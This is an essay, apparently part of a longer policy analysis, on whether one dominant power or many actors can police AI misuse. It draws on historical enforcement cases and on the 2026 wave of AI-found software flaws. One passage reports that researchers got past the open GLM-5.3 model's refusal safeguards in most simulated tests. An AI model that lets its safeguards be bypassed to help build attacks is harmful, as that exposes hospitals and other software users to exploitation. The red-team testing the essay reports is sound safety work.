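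Wohlforth (2012) calls the 59 percent figure a convoluted way to say "Iraq and Afghanistan." He considers the period after 1990 the most peaceful since the modern state system formed in the seventeenth century, by usual measures such as the number of wars, the number of people killed, or an individual's chance of dying in a war. The wars of the early 2020s, above all in Ethiopia and Ukraine, have since made that record look worse, although by then China had become a serious rival to the United States.

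Wohlforth uses the better measure of how dangerous the world was. But Monteiro's mechanism matters to anyone who wants a dominant power to police AI, because a state that fears the enforcer has a reason to build what the enforcer wants to prevent. Neither scholar's evidence is about a true hegemon. Monteiro uses that word for a power that can control how every other state behaves abroad. The United States could not do this because eight other countries had nuclear weapons and could deter it.

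According to *Choosing How to Cooperate*, the link between a dominant power and the absence of major war is also contested over the longer historical record, though some statistical studies support it.

### One enforcer: Britain and the slave trade

Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade is probably the best historical example of one power suppressing a dangerous practice worldwide. Britain had been the largest slave-trading nation, and its ships carried 52 percent of the people transported between 1791 and 1805. Parliament banned the trade for British subjects in 1807. For the next sixty years, Britain bribed, pressed and sometimes forced other countries to do the same.

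Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, estimate that Britain's campaign against the slave trade cost about 5,000 British lives and 1.8 percent of national income a year. Diplomacy, courts and naval patrols accounted for only 0.05 percentage points of that. Nearly all the rest came from the consequences of giving up slavery, including lost trade, higher sugar prices and compensation to slave owners.

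Britain's naval campaign against the slave trade produced results slowly. According to The Conversation's *Royal Navy sailors were appalled by conditions on slave ships*, the West Africa Squadron had up to 36 vessels and more than 4,000 men at its peak in the 1840s and 1850s. It freed nearly 200,000 people, about 6 percent of the 3.2 million whom traders took from West Africa between 1808 and 1863. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), which summarizes new archival research by the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan, puts the number freed at 150,000.

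Slave ships were fairly easy to recognize because they had to carry hundreds of captives across an ocean to known markets. Britain found it harder to get permission to stop them. Traders switched to the flag of whichever country refused British searches, and an average of 525,000 captives per decade still crossed the Atlantic from 1811 to 1850. The United States banned slave imports in 1808 but did almost nothing until 1862 to stop traders from using its flag. France agreed to mutual searches in 1831, but French anger at the searches forced Britain to suspend the agreement in 1845.

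A single holdout could therefore shelter much of the trade. The trade ended because the remaining markets closed. France freed its slaves in 1848, Brazil began to enforce its own import ban in 1850, and Cuba did the same in 1867. Britain did much to close these markets. A British law of 1845 let the navy seize Brazilian slave ships, and a short naval conflict in 1850 pushed Brazil to enforce its ban. Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with ending about 80 percent of the trade. Gwee and Tan find that the patrols were at best modestly effective, but this is compatible with a large British role because pressure on governments achieved more than chasing ships.

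Even this dominant navy relied on other countries' consent. In *Slave Trade on Trial*, Martinez argues that treaties enforced by international and national courts were essential to ending the trade. Britain risked war when it acted without consent, and the campaign contributed to war scares with the United States in 1841 and Spain in 1853.

The case also fits hegemonic stability theory poorly, because Britain lost money by providing this public good. Gwee and Tan studied parliamentary votes on whether to end the patrols and found that moral conviction best explained support for keeping them. Kaufmann and Pape trace that conviction largely to a religious movement to reform British society. Being able to enforce a rule did not by itself give Britain a reason to enforce it, and an equally strong country with different domestic politics might have protected the slave trade.

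### Joint enforcement: nuclear weapons since 1968

Some early writers expected that only a world ruler could control nuclear weapons. Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, recall that in 1947 James Burnham predicted either the destruction of civilization or a world empire with a monopoly on the bomb. Neither has happened in the nearly eighty years since.

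The United States and the Soviet Union worked together to limit the number of nuclear states, even while they prepared for war with each other. They led the drafting of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections of their nuclear plants. In return, the nuclear states promised to share civilian technology and work toward disarmament.

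In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do. Five of them had tested one before 1968, and Israel probably had one by then. India, Pakistan and North Korea acquired them later. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

In 1977, rival powers worked together to enforce the rule. A Soviet satellite photographed what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa's Kalahari desert, and Moscow told Washington. Pressure from both superpowers and several European governments stopped the test, but South Africa continued its program and finished its first bomb within a few years.

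Much of the daily enforcement of nuclear nonproliferation was less cooperative. The United States pressed its allies Taiwan and South Korea to give up weapons programs, and the Soviet Union kept tight control of the nuclear fuel it supplied to Eastern Europe. Each superpower dominated its own bloc, so the arrangement was a coalition between two regional hegemons. Enforcement did not obviously work better once only one superpower remained. Pakistan tested its first bomb in 1998 and North Korea in 2006, although Pakistan had probably been able to build one since the 1980s.

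Nuclear programs are moderately visible because they need uranium, large plants and specialized equipment, and seismographs around the world can detect a test. But inspectors can miss a great deal. Iraq ran a secret enrichment program while it was a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors learned its full extent only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War.

A holdout can do serious damage without destroying the system. The Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. But other nuclear states can deter a government that gets the bomb, and the treaty still restrains everyone else. That protection would disappear if the next holdout sold its technology to people whom nobody can deter.

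### No enforcer: smallpox, and the weapons program that followed

The campaign against smallpox began in 1958, when the Soviet deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, urged the World Health Organization to eradicate the disease worldwide. Its members adopted the goal the next year. Progress was slow until 1967, when the organization expanded the campaign under an American doctor, Donald Henderson. Smallpox was then infecting more than ten million people a year. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

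The Soviet Union gave more than a billion doses of vaccine, and the United States provided money and experts. No power could order countries to take part, though some vaccination teams in South Asia used force against people who refused.

Every government wanted smallpox gone, and almost everything about the disease made cooperation easy. It caused a rash on the face, and people rarely spread it before they looked ill, so health workers could find the sick and vaccinate the people around them. The vaccine left a scar that showed who was already protected. The virus also could not persist in animals.

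One country that refused to cooperate could have kept the virus alive, so eradication was a pure weakest-link good. But that country could not have undone the protection that others already had. Its neighbors could have kept vaccinating, though they would have had to do so indefinitely.

While the Soviet Union was helping to eradicate smallpox, it was also running a secret biological weapons program. In 1972 it had signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such programs but had no inspectors. Jebari and Adler report that the Soviet program could produce up to 90 tons of weaponized smallpox, and that it accidentally released anthrax spores in 1979. Western governments learned how large the program was mainly from scientists who defected in 1989 and 1992.

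The same government thus publicly cooperated in fighting smallpox while secretly preparing to use it as a weapon. The disease was easy to see, but a laboratory growing the virus for weapons could pass for one making vaccines.

Inspectors with far more power had trouble too. After the Gulf War, the United Nations sent teams into Iraq with a right to search almost anywhere, backed by sanctions and American air power. Few countries have been supervised more closely by outsiders, yet Iraq hid its biological weapons program for four years. It admitted the program existed only in 1995, after inspectors had found large unexplained imports of material for growing bacteria. A hegemon could insist on inspections that the Soviet Union would have refused, but it could not be sure of finding what it was looking for.

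Across these cases, success depended less on the number of enforcers than on whether anyone could see the activity and whether others could protect themselves from anyone who refused to cooperate. Britain needed sixty years to suppress the Atlantic slave trade even with the world's strongest navy, while rival states with no common enforcer eliminated smallpox in about twenty. The comparison is rough because slave traders were defending a huge and profitable business, whereas nobody made money from smallpox. These are also famous cases, and a wider sample might show a different pattern.

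AI misuse could resemble any of these historical cases. The chips that train the largest models can be counted, like uranium plants. Once someone has published a model's weights, copying them is easier to hide than anything the Royal Navy had to find. An engineered pathogen may be the worst case, because a laboratory can conceal it and a single release can reach everyone.

### Measuring the balance between attack and defense

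In all these cases, the danger from a holdout depended on how well other people could defend themselves. Jervis's 1978 article defined the offense-defense balance as a cost ratio and combined it with the separate question of whether weapons for attack look different from weapons for defense.

| | Attack and defense look different | They look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Defense has the advantage | Safest: states can protect themselves without frightening others | States worry about each other but can usually all be secure |
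| Offense has the advantage | Peaceful states can show their intentions, but aggressors remain a threat | Most dangerous: preparing to defend looks like preparing to attack |

Leaders act on their beliefs about whether attack or defense has the advantage, but they may learn only by fighting whether those beliefs are right. Before 1914, European leaders expected railways and modern artillery to bring quick victories, and planned to attack early. Instead, trenches and machine guns held the Western Front in place for years. After that war, many expected defense to win again, but Germany defeated France in six weeks in 1940.

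Even after a war, one number can't describe the balance between attack and defense. The Course Correct, an online essay series, illustrates this with invented countries. A flat country that wants half of a mountainous neighbor's territory might have to spend three times what the neighbor spends on defense. If it wants all the territory, equal spending might be enough, because the neighbor has too few people to hold every valley. If the mountainous country attacks instead, it might need to spend only a sixth of what the flat country spends on defense.

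The same pair of countries therefore has a ratio of 3 to 1 in one direction and 1 to 6 in the other. Multiplying the two gives 1 to 2, so attack seems to have the overall advantage even though one of the countries is very hard to invade. Scholars who ask whether a technology such as the tank "favors offense" have to average over many pairs and many aims, and they have no agreed way to do it.

### Six centuries of war deaths and fifty years of computing

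The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok looks at the damage that attacks have done. He argues that if new technology often upset the balance between attack and defense, the damage should have changed with it, and over the long run it has not.

Tabarrok's main evidence is the share of the world's population that died in war each year from 1400 to 2013. The rate varies enormously from year to year but shows almost no long-term trend. It was about the same in 1640, when armies fought with swords and horses, as in 1940, when they had tanks and aircraft.

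His second example is computing power, which has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, so anyone with a phone now has more of it than the largest companies had then. Yet losses from computer crime are still small compared with the value of the internet economy. He adds that reading a human genome has become about a million times cheaper without any noticeable increase in biological attacks.

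Tabarrok's tentative explanation is that attackers have to defend themselves too. An invader has to hold the land it takes, and a hacker needs secure computers. A technology that makes attacking easier also exposes the attacker, so it may do little to change who wins. He still expects AI to transform society, but thinks people who predict a huge shift in attackers' favor need strong evidence that this time will be different.

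The explanation is plausible for governments and criminal gangs, but it does not apply to the apocalyptic residual, who may have nothing to defend after an attack.

The long-run trend in war deaths also obscures large swings. The death rate moves between roughly 1 and 100 per 100,000 people a year, which in a world of eight billion is the difference between 80,000 and 8 million deaths a year. Because the rate returns to its average after a few decades, it looks stable over six centuries, even though far more people die during the peaks. Similarly, if deaths from deliberate epidemics rose ten-thousandfold and then fell back as defenses improved, the long-run trend might also be flat.

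War deaths also don't measure the balance between attack and defense very well. They depend on how many people a state can mobilize and how much suffering a population will accept before it gives up. On the Western Front of the First World War, the defender had a strong advantage, and millions died partly because neither side could win. A quick conquest may kill far fewer people.

The computing evidence has a different weakness because people avoid putting valuable things where they can't protect them. Online shopping and banking grew after researchers invented public-key encryption in the 1970s, which lets two strangers communicate secretly without first meeting to agree on a key. During the Second World War, mathematicians could read the German military's Enigma messages, but modern encryption is strong enough that spies usually look for a way around it, such as by tricking someone into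 revealing a password.

That was a large shift in favor of defense, but it does not show up in the share of the internet economy that criminals steal, because damage rates cover only the activities that people considered safe enough to take up. Without that shift, people would have kept their money and secrets offline. The internet would be much smaller, and losses might still be a small part of it.

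Constant losses can also hide rising spending on defense. Tabarrok reports that American military spending on cybersecurity grew by about 4 percent a year from 1980 to 2020, to nearly five times its original level. He reads this as stability, because the online economy was also growing. But his figures don't show how much protection each dollar bought, so we can't tell from them whether defense became harder.

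The genome figures are the weakest of the three. Reading DNA is different from building a virus, and a fall in price from a thousand times too expensive to a hundred times too expensive makes no difference to a terrorist who still can't afford the method. Sequencing had also been cheap for less than a decade when Tabarrok wrote, which is a short time in which to observe a rare kind of attack.

The survival of record-keeping societies since 1400 is weak evidence that the next technology will be survivable. If a technology had ever destroyed civilization, nobody would be here to keep the records, and better data could not fill that gap. Also, for most of that time, nobody had the means to destroy civilization.

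Tabarrok's argument is still a useful check on confident predictions. Cheap computers did not leave every bank defenseless against hackers, largely because the people with something to lose kept paying to protect it. Many people in the 1970s would have predicted otherwise. His evidence supports the view that defenders usually adapt when attacks are frequent and each does limited damage, but it offers little guidance about rare, enormous attacks.

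### Statecraft and technology

The Course Correct argues from research on war that peace comes more from statecraft than from inventions, and that even a purely protective technology can make war more likely. Both claims should worry anyone who relies on better defenses.

In another of its invented examples, a country builds an impenetrable wall against one hostile neighbor. A second neighbor has contagious biological weapons but has never used them, because the disease would spread back across the border to its own people. The wall removes that danger, so the second neighbor can now attack.

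Missile defense is an example of the same problem. A shield that could stop most incoming missiles would protect its owner from attack, but it would also let the owner strike first and survive the weakened retaliation. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to strict limits on such shields. They made themselves safer by remaining vulnerable to each other, a choice they could not have reached just by comparing the costs of attack and defense.

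The criticism is strongest when the defender might also become an attacker. It applies less to a hospital air filter, which does not help anyone launch a missile. The Course Correct accepts that in some conflicts, such as lone-wolf bioterrorism, it makes sense to treat the attacker and the defender as fixed, and it still finds some defensive technology very promising. It objects to treating invention as a substitute for alliances, investigation and the ability to stop a threat before it arrives.

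The historical cases suggest that diplomacy and technology usually work together. Diplomacy stopped South Africa's planned nuclear test, but only after a satellite had found the site. Eradicating smallpox took agreement between Cold War rivals and a freeze-dried vaccine that survived tropical heat. The Biological Weapons Convention was a diplomatic achievement, but it failed to restrain the Soviet Union because nobody had a reliable way to see inside the laboratories.

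### How far the past applies to powerful AI

None of these cases involved machines that could plan an attack or design a weapon better than people can, but they are still good evidence about how governments behave. Rival powers can cooperate against a shared danger while they threaten each other, and a dominant power can fail for decades to get what it wants. AI does not obviously change the political motives behind that cooperation or those failures.

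The historical cases provide much less evidence about speed. Britain had sixty years and the smallpox campaign had twenty, while open-weight AI models are only months behind closed ones. A coalition that took a decade to form could still control capabilities that require scarce chips, but it would be too late to control one that anyone can download within months.

Preventing AI misuse may also involve far more actors than these cases did. Britain had to change the behavior of a few governments that controlled the main markets, and the nuclear treaty covers fewer than two hundred. If AI gives millions of individuals the ability to cause a catastrophe, there is no precedent for policing them all, either by one power or by many.

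Some critics of Tabarrok reject comparisons with human technology altogether. They think superhuman AI is more like an invasive species or a new pathogen, and point out that nearly all species that ever lived are extinct. This comparison fits an AI that pursues its own aims better than one that follows a person's orders.

Better AI could help inspectors as well as attackers. The inspectors in Iraq worked out the truth partly by comparing import records with what the country's hospitals could plausibly use. Software could make such comparisons for every laboratory supplier in the world at once, but an attacker with similar software could learn which purchases would look suspicious and avoid them.

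## Cybersecurity: what AI in wide use has shown

Computer security is the closest real-world test of what happens when many people own powerful AI. Attackers and defenders both use AI, and no authority polices all of them. A criminal can break into a hospital's network from another country, out of reach of the police where the hospital is.

The trial became much more serious in April 2026, when Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) call it the first AI that could build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish by itself, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, which they published on Anthropic's own site. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) rejects the idea that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. But finding a flaw is a different skill from building an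 attack that uses it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about fifteen tests, mostly of attack-building, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend.

### Why software may come to favor defense

In July 2025 Vitalik Buterin forecast that defense would win in the long run, which these events can partly test. Once everyone has AI that finds flaws, he argues, a developer can run it on each new version of a program and fix what it finds before release. An attacker who then runs similar AI on the finished program should find nothing useful. Many security professionals instead think that truly secure software is a lost cause, and that the best anyone can do is patch flaws quickly and keep a stock of secret flaws for retaliation.

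Part of the evidence is that software written with the best techniques has had fewer and fewer bugs per thousand lines of code. That evidence is thin, since the trend line comes from a survey by an AI research tool. Buterin also points to the spread of sandboxing, which confines a program so that a flaw in it can't expose the rest of the machine. Bankless (2026) summarizes a later post in which Buterin puts more weight on mathematical proofs that software is correct. Such proofs have always taken experts a long time to write, and AI could make writing them much faster.

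Buterin acknowledges limits to the forecast. If only attackers have a superhuman bug finder, they will find plenty of bugs in the short term. Some flaws come from a developer's confusion about what the program should do, and searching the code won't fix that. Companies may also use cheaper programming to write more code instead of safer code, at least for parts that don't affect security. Buterin doesn't think the last two problems apply to systems that keep people alive, and admits to being more optimistic than many experts.

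The forecast is about flaws that developers catch before release. Nearly all the evidence from 2026 is about flaws in programs already in use, so it is a better test of the transition than of the eventual balance.

### What a hundred thousand flaws measure

Researchers and software companies list known security flaws in a public catalog, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, whose entries are called CVEs. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), an article on a German website about AI, reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new CVEs for 2026 by November 13. Another tracker had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck thinks that people searching code with AI account for most of the increase.

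The pace also rose during the year. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of software flaws, lists 57,883 new entries in the first eight months, or about 1,700 a week. To reach VulnCheck's total by mid-November, new entries would then have had to average about 4,000 a week. The two trackers may count slightly differently, but not by enough to explain the jump.

A CVE count measures how many flaws people have found and reported, not how many exist. It rises when defenders find and fix old mistakes as well as when programmers make new ones. Part of the growth also comes from the catalog's managers allowing more organizations to issue entries.

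VulnCheck finds that attackers have used about 1.4 percent of the listed flaws, and that this share has stayed steady. Because the number of listed flaws has grown, that share amounts to about 670 flaws for 2025 and about 1,400 for 2026. If the share is right for both years, defenders faced about twice as many exploited flaws in 2026 as in 2025. Zero Day Clock refuses to divide attacks by catalog entries, because a change in who may file an entry would change the result. Flaws listed in the last week have also had little time to attract attackers. The percentage also doesn't measure how many victims each flaw affects, and a single flaw in a popular program can expose thousands of organizations.

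The flaws AI finds have not been especially useful to attackers so far. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, reports a VulnCheck researcher's view that AI was helping people find flaws more than it was helping exploit them.

The best evidence for Buterin's forecast comes from Microsoft. *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs on Security, 2026) reports that the company fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year. Microsoft credits language models for the volume. The figure counts fixes released, and some customers will have been slow to install them. Still, a company that owns its code, pays its engineers and can send updates straight to customers' machines was able to fix a very large number of newly discovered flaws.

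### Why fixing lags behind finding

Volunteers and small teams without Microsoft's resources maintain many of the open-source programs that commercial products contain. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of the flaws that its models have found in such programs. These were the totals on November 2, 2026.

| Stage | Findings | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Everything the models flagged as a possible flaw |
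| Reviewed | 6,376 | Candidates that outside security firms checked |
| Confirmed | 6,009 | Real flaws, in those firms' judgment |
| Reported | 5,087 | 1,862 sent after outside review and 3,225 sent without it |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Reports that a maintainer answered |
| Patched | 629 | Flaws for which maintainers released a fix |

The outside firms had checked only about one candidate in six, and Anthropic says this human review limits how many flaws it can report. A maintainer who receives a report has to reproduce the problem, judge how serious it is, write a fix that doesn't break anything else, and release it. Users then have to install it. AI has sped up finding flaws far more than the later steps, so reports of unfixed flaws pile up.

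Critics of the project count even fewer fixes. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) finds 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger of individual findings, only 15 more than in early September. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, compares the 217 with 4,866 other flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. That would mean about 4 percent were fixed, compared with 12 percent by the dashboard's totals. The dashboard includes every fix Anthropic knows of, even if the maintainer never replied, and the ledger may be updated more slowly.

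VulnCheck also points to more than 1,600 duplicates, and argues that the longer a finding waits, the more likely it is that somebody else will find it first. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) attributes many of the duplicates to the models reporting the same flaw twice. VulnCheck is more convincing about wasted effort, because time spent on false reports leaves maintainers less time for real ones. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service. They rejected 19 and rated the other six as low in severity.

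The dashboard leaves out a lot of successful defense. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco fix flaws they find in their own products without reporting them there. The figure in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) is nearly thirty times the number of fixes on the dashboard. Many of those issues may have been minor, but the contrast suggests that the shortage is mostly of staff and of control over the code, and that organizations with both can fix the flaws they find.

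Old software is the hardest to protect. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* predicts that attackers will concentrate on programs in which defenders can find flaws but can't reliably patch them. It also describes a possible future in which AI agents repair software automatically wherever it runs. But vendors currently control when patches arrive, so license agreements would have to change before customers could let an AI do this.

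### Project Glasswing and the race to patch

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview to selected organizations but not to the public. The aim was to let these organizations repair their software before attackers had anything similar. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Finds 10,000+ CVEs in One Month* (2026) lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the partners. Within weeks, the participants had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

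The window was short. On August 14 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model it had trained specifically to find software flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company held back the weights for two weeks while it tested its safeguards and let only chosen security partners use the model. It then published the weights, less than five months after Glasswing began. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives the model's size as 320 billion parameters. That is about a ninth the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which means many more people can afford to run it.

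Z.ai had trained the model to refuse malicious requests, but Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get around its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in that result, though safeguards on a downloadable model are bound to be weaker.

Open models are usually estimated to trail the best closed models in hacking ability by about four to seven months. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, finds that GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two slightly older open models and, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, puts them four to seven months behind,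 compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI, the American government's AI testing center, judges that GLM-5.2, released in June, matched the hacking ability of a model Anthropic had released in February.

Part of the difference comes from the starting date. Barry looks back from October, when GLM-5.3 had already been out for weeks, but the date that matters to an attacker is the day of release.

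Patching takes longer than that for much open-source software, as Anthropic's totals imply. By May 22 the company had reported 1,596 flaws, and maintainers had fixed 97 of them. By November 2 they had made 629 fixes in total. Even if all of those fixes were for flaws reported by May 22, about 60 percent of those flaws would still have been unfixed more than five months later. Anthropic later removed some duplicates and withdrawn reports, which would lower that share, but many of the fixes were surely for later reports, which would raise it.

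Once a flaw becomes public, defenders have only days to fix it before attackers use it. In November 2026 VulnCheck published details of many flaws in OpenEMR, free medical records software that an estimated 100,000 health care providers use. It also set up decoy copies of the software in seven countries. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that attackers began exploiting five of the flaws within 24 hours. Over the next 23 days, the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks from just 12 internet addresses. The decoys held no real patient records, but a clinic that updates its software once a month would have been open to the same attacks for weeks. None of these flaws had appeared in the American government's list of exploited vulnerabilities, so official figures can miss a good deal of exploitation.

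A published security fix can help attackers by revealing where the flaw is. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) shows that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks from fixes that developers had made public but had not yet delivered to users.

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) responds to this speed. The company normally tells a program's maintainers about a flaw privately and publishes the details later. From January 2027, it will shorten the wait before publication from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws, and will wait 45 days for the rest. The old deadline was based on the assumption that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw in the meantime. Anthropic now sees flaws rediscovered more often, because different models can increasingly find the same bugs. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, this overlap would favor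 defenders, but only once users have installed the fix.

The shorter deadline is a gamble because it puts pressure on slow vendors but also means attackers will learn of some flaws before a fix exists. Anthropic makes an exception for hard-to-update software, such as the programs that run critical infrastructure, and will agree on a separate schedule with each vendor.

### Attacks in the fall of 2026

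Attacks increased soon after the window closed. On November 24 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September (CyberScoop 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed models. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the agency found no new methods. It thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

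This is an expert agency's judgment about the cases it knows of, and it gives no count. It leaves out attacks that nobody noticed, which may well be more skillful.

Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, according to *Double Trouble* (Nippon.com, 2026). In the spring it had been receiving fewer than 200 a month, so the daily rate had risen almost eightfold. The figure counts reports filed by organizations, so some of the break-ins may have happened earlier, and one break-in at a shared supplier could lead several of its customers to file. Observers suspect AI in many of the cases, but the count alone is not enough to confirm this.

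The timing fits the spread of GLM-5.3 and similar models but doesn't prove the connection. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), an essay by a researcher who writes about open models, describes a wave of critical flaws that people had started to call "Black October." Emergency responders were stretched, but Lambert takes even this as a sign that the system was working, because people and money were moving toward the problem. Lambert expects the number of flaws to keep rising for a long time before it levels off.

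Attackers mostly did not need new flaws. In *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, security writer Sanabria (2026) saw no increase in the use of previously unknown flaws as of mid-September, and guesses that years-old ones were still giving attackers enough to exploit. In the first week of September, according to Zero Day Clock, attackers were still trying flaws that had been public since 2017.

The backlog of AI-found flaws probably did not cause most break-ins in 2026, because attackers had easier ways in. If organizations install their overdue updates, attackers will have more reason to turn to the new flaws. By then, maintainers may have fixed many of them or only a few.

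Following the British agency's advice does not require a hegemon either. A hospital can install updates without anyone's permission, and an ordinary national law can require it to. A dominant power could impose the same requirement in every country, which might help where governments are careless, but it would still face a shortage of people to do the work.

### Companies as gatekeepers

Someone had to decide which defenders would get Mythos Preview first, and it was Anthropic rather than a government or international body. Its partners were mostly large American companies. The choice was defensible because billions of people depend on the software these companies run, but a hospital network in Brazil, for example, had no say in the decision and no way to appeal it.

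Outsiders could not easily check the reasons either. Schneier on Security's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* notes that some observers suspected the real reason was a shortage of computer chips and security was an excuse, while others believed Anthropic was acting on its safety mission.

Access has since become wider and more formal. In *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, Todd reports that Anthropic merged Glasswing and another program into three tiers of access in October. Both Anthropic and OpenAI now require organizations to register before using the models best at attacking software. Z.ai also picked its own partners during its two-week delay, but it argues against lasting control of this kind. Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that the company thinks advanced defensive tools should be available to open-source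 developers and small security teams, not just to a few companies with closed models.

Z.ai has a point about who needs help, since the maintainers with the longest queues often have the least money. Anthropic has responded by offering them free scans and subscriptions, which help find flaws and perhaps write fixes. But one company still decides which projects count as critical.

These companies do some of what a hegemon would do. They set conditions for using a dangerous capability, watch how customers use it, and can cut customers off. They can do this on their own servers across borders, and faster than any treaty body could. But they have no power over anyone who uses another model. Anthropic controlled the capability only while it had a lead, and it could not stop Z.ai from publishing GLM-5.3, make maintainers fix their programs, or arrest anyone.

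A company's gatekeeping can therefore open the defensive window and determine who benefits from it, but it can't replace enforcement once the window has closed. During the window, gatekeeping also concentrates power, as governments have noticed, because a company with a list of unfixed flaws in the world's software could do great damage if it, or someone who broke into its systems, exploited them.

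### The dispute over weaknesses in encryption

OpenAI and Anthropic used AI to find weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and passwords secret, and told the American government. The question of who controls dangerous knowledge became more urgent in early December 2026, when the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause this research and to limit any further work to a small team in contact with the agency. Digg (2026) relays the report in *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*.

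The companies answered on December 5 in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), but did not announce a pause. They say that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public, that they have restricted access to the findings, and that they are adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues against slowing down (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026). She wants researchers to disclose weaknesses carefully, but she says a pause could leave defenders ignorant of something others are about to learn, because no one can assume that a discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

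One argument for delay is that replacing encryption takes much longer than patching a program, because every device that communicates may have to change. In 2016 the American standards agency began looking for encryption that could resist quantum computers. It published the first standards in 2024, and organizations still had to install them. Updates also can't restore the secrecy of messages that somebody recorded years ago if the encryption that protected them fails. A few extra months before the details spread would be valuable if people used them to replace the encryption.

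It is doubtful that a pause would gain those months. The request went to two American companies and could not bind a Chinese one. By Raschka's measure, open models were only about three months behind in general ability. The lag for new mathematics could be longer, because the companies may have used models stronger than any they sell. But other researchers now know there is something to find, which is also the difficulty Szilard faces in Bostrom's story of the easy bomb.

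The NSA also has conflicting interests, because it protects American communications but reads foreign ones, and a weakness that only it knows about is useful to it. This strengthens Goldwasser's argument, since defenders elsewhere would have to trust an agency with a motive to leave some weaknesses unfixed. Unlike the NSA, a hegemon could order every laboratory to stop, but it couldn't be sure that the order had reached everyone, and it might also be tempted to leave weaknesses unfixed.

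So far the dispute has led to a compromise. The companies keep working but limit who sees the results, and they chose those limits themselves. No outside body has confirmed how serious the weaknesses are, and the people who will have to replace the encryption don't know how much time they have.

### Why software is a forgiving test

The world had no common enforcer in 2026, and its computer networks were damaged but kept working. This mildly supports the idea that a balance among many actors can protect against AI misuse. However, two features of cybersecurity made this an easier test than others might be.

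Most of the damage could be repaired. A company can restore its files from a backup, a bank can issue new cards, and a developer can fix a program after the first victims report a problem. But nobody can make a stolen medical record private again, and an attack that shuts down a hospital can kill patients. In late October, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Still, each loss had a limit, and other defenders learned something from each one, whereas the release of a pathogen can't be undone once it has begun to spread.

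Defenders could also deter most of the attackers just by making attacks unprofitable, because the attackers Sanabria describes want easy money and avoid extra work. The apocalyptic residual would keep trying even then, and would have little reason to prefer the cheap, familiar methods that good security practice stops.

The Binance theft shows where deterrence already fails. American authorities blame North Korean hackers, according to *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (The Record, 2026). North Korea's government is very unlikely to arrest them, and its nuclear weapons discourage other countries from trying. Supporters of a common enforcer worry about this gap in policing. The world can currently live with it because, even when thieves take billions of dollars, everyone else can still protect the money that remains.

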